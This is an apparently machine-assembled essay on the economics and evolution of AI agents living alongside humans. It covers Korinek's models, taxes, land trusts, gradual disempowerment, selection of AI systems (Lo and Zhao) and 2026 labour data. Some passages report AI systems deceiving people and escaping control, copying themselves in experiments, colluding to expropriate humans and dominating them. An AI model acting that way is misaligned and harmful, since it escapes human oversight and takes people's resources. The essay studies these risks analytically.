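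## Can humans live on property and public support instead of wages?

If wages fall to the cost of the compute that could do the same work, people will need income from somewhere else. Many people already live without wages. A retired couple with a paid-off house and a public pension, for example, may live comfortably without working. Whether everyone could live like that indefinitely depends on who owns the things people need, what those things cost, and who can collect taxes.

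### People and machines in the same equations

Economists usually treat people as agents who consume and machines as objects that people invest in. Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, instead builds his comparison of food and electricity into a model. In it, people and machines both supply work, and both multiply when they get more than they need. If L is the number of people or of machines, and each receives x in resources, the number in the next period is

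L′ = G(x) × L

where G is a growth factor that rises with x. Subsistence is the amount of resources at which G equals 1, so that numbers hold steady. For a machine, it covers electricity, repairs and eventual replacement. In the simplest version, the economy makes a single good that can maintain either a person or a machine, and its output is

Y = T^α × (AₕLₕ + AₘLₘ)^(1−α)

Here Lₕ and Lₘ are the numbers of people and machines, and Aₕ and Aₘ are the amount of work each person and each machine does. T is a resource that nobody can make more of, such as land or energy, and its owners receive a share α of all income.

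Korinek then draws a frontier of the largest human and machine populations that can last together. The human population is largest at one end, where people own all of T and machines get only enough to keep running. He remarks that such machines could be called "emancipated but broke". At the other end there are no people, and machines produce only for other machines.

Machines raise the human maximum if

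(1 − α) × Aₘ/sₘ > Aₕ/sₕ

where s is subsistence. If α is a half, a machine has to do more than twice as much work as a person for each unit of resources it uses. A less efficient machine takes more than it adds, so people do best without it. A more efficient one leaves a surplus that people can live on.

In a simple example, a piece of land can support 100 people before machines arrive that do ten times as much work as a person with the same resources. If people own all the land, it can then support 278 people, or the original 100 at 2.6 times subsistence. But rent rises fivefold and the wage falls by four-fifths, to a tenth of what a person needs to live, so people are better off only because they collect the rent. If machines own some of the land, they spend their rent on more machines, which pushes rents up and wages down further.

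| Share of the land that people own | Number of people the economy supports |
|---|---|
| All of it, with no machines | 100 |
| All of it | 278 |
| Half | 203 |
| A fifth | 96 |
| A tenth | 50 |
| None | 0 |

No machine in this example seizes anything. People who own nothing disappear because rising rents and falling wages put subsistence out of reach.

Korinek concludes that as machines keep improving, human wages and population fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that people stay at the human maximum, with no property rights for machines. The second is that the fixed resources needed to make people's goods are of no value to machines, which ecologists would call zero overlap. The third is that machines need something that only human workers can help to make.

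The first condition is stricter than the example requires. If people kept a tenth of the land while machines became another ten times as efficient, that tenth would support 478 people instead of 50. A fixed share of the land is therefore enough, and the danger is that people's share will keep shrinking.

The model also assumes that people multiply until their incomes fall to subsistence, which rich populations no longer do. Korinek (2019), in *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, allows for this with a version in which resources limit population growth only when incomes fall below subsistence. He also estimates that household consumption made up 68 percent of spending in the American economy in 2018, and that investment, which he counts as the machines' share, made up 18 percent. Government accounted for the rest.

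### Getting richer while owning less

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists ways in which machines could gain resources under ordinary property law. They might start with some, produce more than people do, or be more patient. Patience could be enough by itself. Suppose people own 99 percent of all wealth and AI-run funds own 1 percent. All wealth earns 10 percent a year. People spend 3 points of that and reinvest 7, while the funds spend nothing. The two sides own equal amounts when

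0.99 × 1.07ᵗ = 0.01 × 1.10ᵗ

which happens after about 166 years. People are by then 75,000 times as rich as they were at the start. After another 166 years they own only 1 percent of everything, though they are still getting richer.

The same gap would open between people who reinvest and people who spend. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, explain why this gap tended to narrow in the past. Extra machines were of little use without workers to run them, so returns on capital fell and wages rose. That would no longer happen if machines needed no workers.

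The funds would catch up sooner if they were also better investors, as Grace expects. At 12 percent a year instead of 10, they would catch up in about 101 years. People could hire AI advisers to close the gap in returns, but Trammell and Patel think large investors would still do better, because some of the best opportunities are closed to small savers. Private companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today.

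Falling behind in wealth doesn't harm people if they only want things that are easy to make more of, but the supply of land is limited. If land stays the same fraction of all wealth, its price rises 149,000-fold in the first 166 years. That is about twice the increase in human wealth, so the average person's wealth buys about half as much land as it did at the start. After 332 years, it buys about a hundredth as much.

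A family that already owns its house and fields can ignore the price of land as long as it never sells, but avoiding a sale may be hard. By the time the two sides are equal, the price of land is rising 8.5 percent a year. Land returns 10 percent a year in total, like everything else, so rent is only 1.5 percent of the land's value. A family that owns only land and spends 3 percent of its wealth a year has to sell some land every year to cover the difference, and the funds have the money to buy it.

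Many people have no such land. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42 percent own no shares. Much of the poorer half's wealth is in their homes, which are poor investments in an automated economy because most of their value comes from the building and from having other people nearby. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. "Humans own 99 percent" could therefore describe a world in which most humans own almost nothing. The Darden School of Business describes another possibility, considered by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, in which the richest people use technology to enhance themselves until they are in effect a separate species. Ordinary people would then face the same competition from enhanced humans as from AI.

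A small tax would be enough to stop the decline in the human share. Suppose a government takes a fixed percentage of the AI-run funds' wealth each year and adds it to people's savings. The human share then settles at

tax rate ÷ 3 percent

where 3 percent is what people spend. A tax of 1 percent keeps the human share at a third, and a tax of 0.3 percent keeps it at a tenth. If the share falls below that level, the payments become large compared with what people have left, and it recovers. Human wealth therefore passes the ecologists' invasion test for as long as someone collects the tax.

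### Would human property stay secure?

People don't usually have to be useful to own property. Children can inherit it, for example. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that foreign companies and non-citizens own property in countries where they can't vote, and that few governments tax it away, because they would lose the benefits of trading with those owners. Humans who had lost their political influence might keep their property for the same reason.

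Salib and Goldstein want to give AI systems a similar interest in the law by letting them make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They are concerned with open conflict, which the question here leaves out, but an agent's reasons for not attacking people are also reasons to respect people's property. In their model, a side that attacks first gains 5,000 and leaves the other with nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. A single trade brings each side only 3, but after 1,667 trades each side has more than it could have gained by attacking. As empirical evidence, they cite an experiment in which Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

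The calculation treats a trade in the distant future as being worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein think that dropping this assumption would generally just mean that more trades were needed, but that isn't always so. If each trade were worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, an endless series would be worth

3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000

and would never match the 5,000. The peace therefore depends on how much future trade with people is worth compared with what people own. Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentive disappears if people have nothing left to offer. Trade in land and other resources gives agents a reason to cooperate only until those resources have changed hands. If energy is what limits AI, agents would also gain by taking the energy that keeps people alive.

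Valuable trade may not protect the people who engage in it. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. The confiscations damaged the country's trade, but the Inquisition kept the proceeds while others bore most of the cost, and the king could do little to stop them. An economy of many AI agents could have the same problem if one agent gained by taking human property and the rest shared the loss.

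The proposal also conflicts with Korinek's first condition, under which machines own nothing. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, argues that AI systems will end up with nearly all capital if they can own it, and will find it hard to do business if they can't. Mowshowitz also expects AI systems to respect each other's property while cooperating to expropriate humans, since rich but powerless groups have often lost their wealth that way.

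One compromise would let agents own money and computers but only rent land. Agents could then sign contracts and keep their earnings, while people kept the land, which is the fixed resource that supports them in Korinek's model. Salib and Goldstein propose other limits. They would deny agents a right to copy or improve themselves freely, and would grant them property rights only on the condition that they don't use their wealth to become more dangerous to people.

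### Could human influence drain away?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens work, pay taxes and staff the army, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. If AI systems take over these roles, elections may continue but put less pressure on governments. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs. The latter could happen because AI agents outbid people for land and energy, or because hardly anyone finds it profitable to supply the goods that humans need.

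Public support could even speed up this loss of influence. A government funded by its citizens' taxes depends on their cooperation. If the government instead taxes AI companies and hands out the money, citizens depend on the government. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less attentive to their citizens. Grace thinks that people who had lost these sources of influence would keep only what those with power chose to give them.

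The rentier states are reasonable evidence that such a government can neglect its citizens, but not that it must. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government needs them more than a fully automated state would need its citizens.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that such scenarios of steady decline include feedback that worsens the decline but none that slows it. People interpret what happens to them and organize against it, and they may act on the expectation of a threat, as bank customers do when they start a run. Jedlička expects major social conflict before or during the spread of AI and thinks events could unfold in more ways than these scenarios allow.

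Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence the governments and public opinion that might restrain them. The two sides may be describing different periods. While employers still need workers and armies still need soldiers, a general strike or a lost election can change policy. Either would have less effect once machines did those jobs. Jedlička's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline is inevitable, but it doesn't show that people could reverse it at a late stage.

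### States that spend less on their people

Competition between countries could also weaken public support. Scientific American's 2023 essay on evolution and AI imagines two states run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One state tries to satisfy its people's every wish. The other spends less on its people and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger. It may eventually take over the first state, or decide to do without its own people.

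The strength of this argument depends on how the cost of supporting people changes. Suppose each state's wealth would grow 10 percent a year if it spent nothing on its people. If one state spends 3 percent of its wealth on them every year and the other spends 1 percent, the second will be more than six times as rich after a century, and the gap will keep growing. But suppose the generous state spends 3 percent in the first year and then keeps the amount fixed. After t years its wealth, starting from 1, is

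0.3 + 0.7 × 1.1ᵗ

The generous state's wealth never falls below 70 percent of that of a state that spends nothing. Providing a decent standard of living leaves the generous state permanently poorer, but it doesn't keep falling further behind.

This reply fails if supporting people takes a lot of land. Farming covers about a third of the world's land, and if the value of that land grows as fast as the rest of the economy, the cost of reserving it won't shrink as a share of wealth. The 30 percent gap could also matter in a war. States could avoid the penalty by agreeing to spend similar amounts on their people, which is one reason to favor a global tax on capital, as Trammell and Patel do.

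### Remedies that still work when people are weak

Korinek proposes three remedies for a race for scarce fixed resources: a guaranteed subsistence income, resources reserved for humans, and intervention to steer technology. All three could work while people have the power to demand them, but it is harder to tell whether each would last after people lost that power.

A guaranteed income is the easiest option to introduce but probably also the easiest to lose, since it depends on the government continuing to collect the money. The amount needn't be large relative to a rich automated economy, and Korinek adds that technology may lower the cost of subsistence. *Dos Capital* likewise predicts that a very small tax would support everyone in comfort, provided that people can still enforce it. But a fixed cash payment would buy less if rents and energy prices rose. People would have to keep persuading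 the government to raise it, even after the government no longer needed their work.

Land or energy reserved for people stays reserved by default, without a new vote each year. Reserving it also protects people from price competition with agents, but only if selling it to agents is illegal. Otherwise, poorer owners would sell one by one. In 1887 the United States began dividing the land of Native American reservations into individual plots, many of which their owners could later sell. By 1934 Native Americans' land had shrunk by almost two-thirds, from 138 million acres to 48 million, through government sales of "surplus" land, private sales and unpaid taxes. Congress had changed the rules without needing the consent of the people who lived under them. A human reservation would face the same risk, and the temptation to open it would grow as its land became more valuable.

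Steering technology is the only one of the three that might not need enforcement later. For example, people could develop AI that runs on resources they don't need, or AI that cares about people, which Grace regards as the exception to her argument. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI short of energy might help build fusion reactors. Computer chips would then limit it, and it would give up little by feeding people. But fusion would not create more land, and agents with more energy might grow until they ran short of something else that people need. Steering also has to succeed while people still decide which systems get built, and a country that ignores the restrictions may grow faster than those that accept them.

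The first two remedies could be combined. People could put a large part of the world's land into trusts while they still have the power to do so. The trusts could lease the land to agents but never sell it, and would pay the rent to everyone equally. The income would then rise with the price of land, and no government would have to approve it each year. In the example with 100 people, owning slightly more than a fifth of the land was enough to leave them no worse off than without machines. The trusts would still need courts willing to rule against agents much richer than the trusts.

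## Would competition among AI systems favour those that help humans?

Laws and land trusts can protect people from AI agents that would put the land and energy that people use to other purposes. People would need less protection if the agents that benefited them became the most common. Companies copy the AI systems that do well and retire the others, and over many rounds this competition could change how the surviving systems treat humans.

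### Natural selection or breeding?

Natural selection requires individuals that differ, offspring that resemble their parents, and differences that affect how many offspring each individual leaves. It doesn't require living tissue or a wish to reproduce. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection could apply to competing AI systems and that the most successful ones will probably have undesirable traits. He reasons that selfish species usually do better than species that make sacrifices for others, so the systems that last may be those that pursue their own interests with little regard for humans.

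In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), Boudry and Friederich object that people choose which AI systems to copy. They compare this to domestication, where breeders can plan ahead and select for obedience and gentleness. They doubt that even a ruthless market would necessarily favour selfish AI. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He and Friederich do agree with Hendrycks that superintelligent systems could gravely endanger human societies if they went "feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

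Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Evolvable AI*, make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. But they have less faith in breeders. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains that farmers selected for traits, such as higher milk yield, that didn't weaken their control over the animals. AI companies select for intelligence, which makes a system better at deceiving people and escaping their control. Imperfect control also favours systems that evade it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

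Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that today's methods are still a form of breeding, because humans define the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, so their tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that models have already copied themselves in experiments without explicit instructions to do so. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

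Boudry describes the present accurately, since today's agents still run on compute that human operators supply. But breeders have to check for the traits they want, and customers may check only the price. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 copies of one language model slightly different written instructions and asked all of them the same hard arithmetic question in each of 25 rounds. Every answer earned 100 units of currency, right or wrong. When agents went bankrupt, the researchers replaced them with altered copies of the most profitable ones.

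In one market, each wrong answer cost an agent 500 units, and accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent. In the other, mistakes cost nothing, but agents paid for every token (a word or part of a word) they produced. Token use fell by about half, and accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent because the model makes more mistakes when it doesn't write out its working. By the end, typical instructions in this second market included "You are a silent calculator". The agents never learned the rules of their market, so they could not have deliberately exploited them.

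Selection made the agents useful when it penalised mistakes heavily and nearly useless when it rewarded only brevity. Many real services are much harder to check than a sum, so buyers could easily end up rewarding only brevity without meaning to. But the researchers did the copying themselves and varied only the instructions, so the experiment provides no evidence that agents will start reproducing on their own.

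### Helping humans as insurance

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show that dependence alone does not ensure this. Suppose some AI systems use a tenth of their resources to maintain the power grid. Their rivals use the same grid but put that tenth into copying themselves, so the helpful systems become rarer. Helpful systems survive this competition only if helping brings them a benefit that their rivals don't share.

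Lo and Zhao find such a benefit in the way AI systems fail. In their model, a lineage is a family of copies that follow the same policy. The copies often share software, data and hardware, so a single fault or power shortage can stop all of them at once. Humans then repair some copies and may favour those that helped them. In each cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, a copy either uses some of its resources to help people ("aligned") or uses them all to make more copies ("self-directed"). The behaviour that leaves the most copies becomes more common, so the systems don't need to care about people or plan for failures.

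Suppose a failure happens once in 50 cycles and helping uses 10 percent of a copy's resources. Humans repair every copy that helped and no others, and the systems can't repair themselves. The table compares lineages over 49 normal cycles and one failure. Sizes are scaled so that a lineage that never helped reaches 100 just before the failure.

| Share of copies that help | Size before the failure | Size after the failure |
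|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 5% | 78 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 37 | 7.4 |
| 50% | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| All | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The lineage that never helps grows fastest until the failure destroys it. The one in which every copy helps loses nothing in the failure but has grown much less by then. A lineage in which a fifth of the copies help does best. Helping works like fire insurance, which costs most homeowners more than they ever claim but protects them from losing everything.

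### How much helping does competition favour?

For the case in which humans offer repairs but no other reward, Lo and Zhao derive the share of helpful behaviour that makes a lineage grow fastest in the long run:

f = p/c − (1 − p) × (1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p) × (a/h)/(2s − 1)

If the result is negative, the share is zero, and if it is above 1, every copy helps. Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle, and c is the share of a copy's resources that helping uses. Accuracy, s, is the chance that humans repair a copy that helped. The chance that they mistakenly repair a self-directed copy is 1 − s, so at an accuracy of 0.5 they are equally likely to repair either kind. The systems' own capacity for repair is a, and human capacity is h.

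The term p/c is the value of helping as insurance, which is high when failures are common and the cost of helping is low. The middle term is the value lost because self-directed copies sometimes get repairs without having helped. The last term is the value lost because a lineage that can repair itself needs humans less. With a failure chance of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, p/c is 0.2, which is the most that repairs alone can achieve.

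| Human accuracy | Self-repair as a share of human repair | Favoured share of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 20% |
| 95% | 0% | 15% |
| 90% | 0% | 8% |
| 85% | 0% | 0% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 95% | 10% | 4% |
| 100% | 21% | 0% |

The share reaches zero when human accuracy falls to about 0.86, even if the systems can't repair themselves. It also reaches zero when self-repair exceeds about a fifth of human capacity, even if humans never make a mistake. The incentive to help humans can therefore disappear while AI systems still depend on them.

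Faster copying also weakens the incentive. If failures still came once in 50 years but a cycle lasted three months instead of a year, the chance of failure per cycle would fall from 0.02 to 0.005. If helping still used a tenth of each cycle's resources, the favoured share could be at most 5 percent.

The result also depends on copies of the same system behaving differently. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao consider lineages whose copies all do the same thing in each cycle. Such a lineage can't have just a fifth of its copies help humans as insurance, so selection favours either constant helping or none. With the same failure rate and cost, constant helping wins only if human accuracy is above about 99.4 percent or, with perfect accuracy, if self-repair is below about 0.6 percent of human capacity. These much stricter limits may be more realistic, because copies of one AI model tend to behave alike.

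Paying for help in normal times works much better than offering repairs after a failure. Selection favours constant helping if

(2s − 1) × B ≥ c

where B is the reward as a share of what a copy normally earns. With perfect accuracy, a 10 percent reward covers the cost of helping, and every copy helps. With 90 percent accuracy, the reward has to be 12.5 percent. This is the most hopeful result in the model, because people already pay for services that benefit them. But it only works if somebody pays for the particular behaviour that benefits humans, which the agents in the token market show is not automatic.

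### Would it be enough for humans to survive?

Even if competition favours some helping, humans may need more of it than competition provides. Lo and Zhao suppose that the human population grows at the rate

g + E × (f × b − (1 − f) × d)

where g is its growth without AI and E is the influence of AI, which increases as AI systems become more numerous relative to people. The benefit of helpful activity is b, and the harm from self-directed activity is d. If AI's influence has no upper limit, g eventually becomes negligible, and humans survive only if f is greater than

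d/(b + d)

If help does as much good as self-direction does harm, humans need at least half of AI activity to be helpful. In the example, competition favours a helpful share of at most 20 percent, so help would have to do more than four times as much good as self-direction does harm. If it did nine times as much good, humans would need a helpful share of only 10 percent. For competition to favour that share, human accuracy would have to be at least 92 percent instead of 86, and self-repair could be no more than a tenth of human capacity instead of a fifth. Between these two sets of limits, AI systems still help people, but too little to stop the human population from dying out if AI can outgrow it without human repairs.

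Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 random combinations of settings, assuming no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Competition favoured some helping in 7.9 percent of them and as much as humans needed in 2.4 percent. A reward equal to a fifth of a copy's normal earnings raised the share with enough helping to 36.4 percent. Making four of the assumptions more favourable at once, including more frequent failures and cheaper helping, raised it to 99.7 percent. Nobody has measured the real values of these settings, so the percentages are not probabilities of survival. They show that repairs alone are enough only if several conditions are favourable at once.

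Selection may also take a long time to reach the favoured share. In three simulations that began with mostly helpful systems, getting close to it typically took 600 to 2,200 AI cycles, or 12 to 45 human generations. In one, helpfulness was heading for 20 percent, well below the third that humans needed, but it still averaged at least 87 percent during the first human generation. So even if AI systems behave well now, competition may not favour good behaviour.

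AI systems that improve themselves would change much faster. A companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), compares ordinary natural selection with systems that create several variants of themselves, test them and keep the best. The more variants a system tries, the faster it adapts. But if it tests them against the wrong target, more variants only bring it to the wrong behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving.

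### Growth, backups and free riders

Growth in the AI population can weaken AI systems' incentive to help humans, even if technology does not advance. Suppose each system's capacity for self-repair is 1 percent of the human repair available to it, which makes the favoured share in the example 19 percent. If the AI population grows tenfold while human capacity stays the same, each system can expect only a tenth as much human help. Self-repair is then 10 percent of human repair, and the favoured share falls to 10 percent. The share reaches zero after slightly more than twentyfold growth, which would take less than four and a half years if the AI population doubled every year.

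This dilution applies to repairs that take time and materials for each machine, such as replacing burnt-out chips. A software patch can fix every copy at once, and Lo and Zhao treat repair this way elsewhere in the paper. But software faults are probably among the first that AI systems will learn to fix themselves.

A lineage could also spend resources on its own backups and spare hardware. In the example, each unit of resources spent on helping earns ten units of human repair, so selection favours helping as long as a unit spent on backups yields less than ten. If better technology raises that yield to 11, selection favours backups instead, and the favoured share of helping drops from 20 percent to zero in one step. People would get little advance warning, although the change would still take time to spread through the AI population.

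Human accuracy can also decline, because finding out which systems have really helped takes effort. If helpful AI benefits everyone equally, people who skip this effort benefit just as much. Lo and Zhao treat the choice of whether to check as an inherited trait and show that people who check eventually disappear unless checking gives them some private advantage. Even with that advantage, checking persists only if enough people already do it. In the example, at least 71 percent of people must identify helpful systems perfectly if the rest choose at random, since 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.5 gives the minimum accuracy of about 0.86. Below that level, no AI system has a reason to help, so checking brings no advantage.

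Free riding is a real problem, but inheritance poorly describes how people deal with it. For example, a handful of organizations crash-test cars for everyone, and governments or insurers pay. A public body that tested AI systems and published its results could raise everyone's accuracy, provided that people still had enough influence to fund it and keep it independent. Lo and Zhao accept that institutions could change the result. They also find that direct human control over which systems get copied can favour helpful behaviour but cannot guarantee that it will last.

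### Protection through complete dependence

Butler's idea holds in the extreme case where AI systems can't repair themselves at all and human repair capacity falls towards zero as people become scarce. AI can't eliminate humanity in this case because, as the human population shrinks, each failure destroys more of the AI population, which then does less harm, and people can recover. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, AI systems multiplied until humans declined, collapsed when there were too few people to repair them, and multiplied again once humans were numerous again. If humans stopped making repairs altogether, a 2 percent chance of failure in each cycle would give AI a 64 percent chance of disappearing within 50 cycles, or roughly one human generation.

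People come close to passing the ecologists' invasion test here, but passing it would guarantee only that humans survive, possibly with repeated population collapses. If a few thousand technicians could maintain all the machines, AI's dependence on humans would protect only a few thousand people.

The dependence also has to be almost total. Given enough hardware, a lineage that grows by half each cycle would multiply about 425 million times in the 49 cycles between failures. Even if only one copy in 400 million restarted by itself, the AI population could keep growing without human repairs. Complete dependence is more plausible for chip factories and power stations than for software, because a program can restart from a backup but can't yet rebuild an electrical transformer.

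Once AI systems can repair themselves and outgrow humans, the same link between the two populations can harm people. Fewer humans can do less repair, which weakens the incentive to help them and shrinks the human population further. Growth can also reinforce itself, because more humans can do more repair. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting point, with different random failures. In 52 percent, helping rose within ten human generations to the level that secured human survival. In one successful run, five failures during the first human generation held back the AI population while humans grew. In an unsuccessful run, there was only one failure, and AI became too influential before its incentive to help was strong enough. Frequent early AI breakdowns might therefore be good for people in the long run.

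### A model without prices or property

Lo and Zhao derive the AI side of their model from selection, but they assume the equation for human growth, in which self-directed activity always harms people and helpful activity always benefits them. In a market, either kind of activity can do both harm and good. The company whose agents took over the bookkeeper's clients acted only for profit, yet those clients now pay a tenth of what they used to. An agent that provides free medical advice may run in a data centre that pushes up the price of housing. Whether b or d is larger depends on what people earn, what they own and what they have to buy, none of which appear in the model.

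Owning property could leave humans better off than Lo and Zhao's equation implies. In Korinek's model, for example, landowners can live on rent even if machines never help anyone for free. Lo and Zhao treat all humans alike, so their model has no separate outcomes for landowners and tenants.

Ownership also makes it less plausible that humans would repair agents accurately, as the model assumes. If a fire stopped the data centre outside the bookkeeper's town, its owner would probably restart the most profitable agents first, whatever they had done for the town. The owner might identify profitable agents perfectly and still choose no better than at random between agents that benefit humans in general and agents that harm them. Accuracy in Lo and Zhao's sense would then be 0.5, and at that level competition favours giving no help at all. Accuracy could be even lower if the most harmful agents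 were the most profitable, but the model excludes this case. Taxes on harmful activity or payments for public benefits could bring the owner's interests closer to everyone else's, but the model does not include them.

### Mutual benefit as an assumption

Chakraborty (2026) is more optimistic in *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence*. He borrows the ecological idea of mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species, such as that between flowers and bees. In his model, humans need AI for prediction, coordination and physical work, and AI needs humans for data, energy, maintenance and legal permission. He proves that under certain conditions the two settle into a single stable state of coexistence from any starting point. The proof is sound, but the result follows mainly from how he sets up the model.

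Chakraborty defines a score for coexistence that increases with safety, mutual benefit, reversibility (how easily people can undo a change) and room for AI to develop, and decreases with conflict. He then assumes that society always changes in the direction that raises this score fastest. A simplified version with one variable shows the effect. If x is how well people are doing, it changes at the rate

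b − ax − vx³

where b is support from outside the model, and a and v limit growth. With b = 2 and both limits set to 1, x settles at 1 wherever it starts, because 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. With b = 0, it settles at zero. People do well in the first case because the modeller entered a positive number for their support. The equation contains no rival that gains by withdrawing that support.

The full model also assumes that regulation dampens instability, so the finding that more regulation makes stability easier to achieve follows from that assumption. Lo and Zhao ask why AI systems would keep helping people and find that competition can remove their reason to do so. Chakraborty assumes that people and AI systems will continue to need each other, although he warns that an unbalanced relationship can turn into domination.

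Chakraborty's simulations do produce bad outcomes. He followed human well-being, AI development, regulation and conflict from 1,225 starting points. Of these, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to AI domination and 7 percent to a state in which both sides benefit little. AI domination was more common when AI was already highly developed at the start. In a separate comparison, his index of coexistence was 0.99 with moderate regulation, 0.32 with none and 0.35 with too much. He didn't estimate any of the settings from data, and the starting points are evenly spaced on a grid, so 52.5 percent is the share of those points that lead to coexistence, not the probability of coexistence. Because the simulations reach three different outcomes, his proof of a single stable state doesn't apply to them.

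## What do the first years of AI agents in the economy show?

Nobody has measured the parameters that determine the outcome in models like Lo and Zhao's, but AI now does enough paid work to affect ordinary economic statistics. If AI displaces people, they should find fewer jobs or pay more for the energy and land they need. If it complements them, their work should become more valuable and employers should want more of it. The evidence from 2025 and 2026, most of it American, shows some displacement and some complementarity.

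### The missing office jobs

AI may have reduced the number of jobs for Americans so far, mostly, it seems, through less hiring rather than layoffs. For example, when a clerk at an accounting firm retires, the firm might give her work to an AI agent instead of hiring a graduate, who then has to look for work elsewhere.

Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and the nonprofit RAISE US. The researchers estimate that the United States would now have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did between 2005 and 2019. It has 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place".

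The figure of 1.5 million missing jobs assumes that the old trend would have continued. If white-collar growth had slowed by about 0.65 percentage points a year after 2019 for reasons unrelated to AI, that would account for the whole gap. The report names two possible reasons, higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring spree. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, lists others in slides for the *2026 Colloquium on Global Competitiveness*, including immigration policy and a working-age population that has stopped growing. But a shortage of people would affect every kind of work, and it can't easily explain why Levanon also finds high unemployment among young graduates.

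Excess hiring is a stronger rival explanation. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) reports that finance, insurance, information and professional services have lost jobs since late 2022 while their output has kept growing. Automation would have that effect, but so would companies hiring too many people in 2021 and then learning to manage without them.

The unemployment rate of 4.0 percent in November 2026 may understate any shortage of jobs because it counts only people who are looking for work. The journalist Michael Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by 1 million in a year. If all of those people had kept looking and found nothing, the rate would be about 4.6 percent. Many of them probably retired or left the country, and one economist Rainey quotes thinks that most people who want a job have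 one. But wages rose 3 percent in a year while prices rose 3.7 percent, which suggests a weaker job market, since employers who were desperate for workers would probably have offered more.

Counts of layoffs give a much smaller number. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The same economists estimate that data centres have raised construction employment by 319,000 relative to its trend. The layoff and construction figures measure different things, so the difference of 111,000 between them is not the number of jobs AI has created.

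| Figure | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million missing jobs | The gap between white-collar employment and its trend before the pandemic | Other reasons why the trend may have changed |
| 208,000 layoffs | Cuts for which a company named AI as the reason | Hiring freezes and posts left empty when people leave |
| 11,000 jobs a month | Goldman's estimate, as of June 2026, of AI's net drag on the industries it affects | Effects on other industries |
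| 319,000 construction jobs | Work related to data centres, above the normal trend | The end of those jobs when the buildings are finished |

The layoff count also depends on the reasons companies choose to give. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 job cuts that employers blamed on AI in May 2026, but only 1,265 in October. This 97 percent drop does not reflect a decline in AI's capabilities. A few large announcements can dominate a month's total, and a company may prefer to blame AI when its sales are weak. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, accepts that AI is hurting a few industries but warns against blaming the layoffs on automation alone. He sees little evidence that AI has made workplaces more productive. Levanon, however, credits AI with part of the country's strong productivity growth.

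The construction jobs are a clear case of complementarity, since agents need data centres and people still build them. But these jobs are little help to a graphic designer who has lost her clients, and they last only as long as companies keep building.

### Beginners lose and experienced workers gain

Payroll records show more precisely whose work has changed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to track between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could do, and compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

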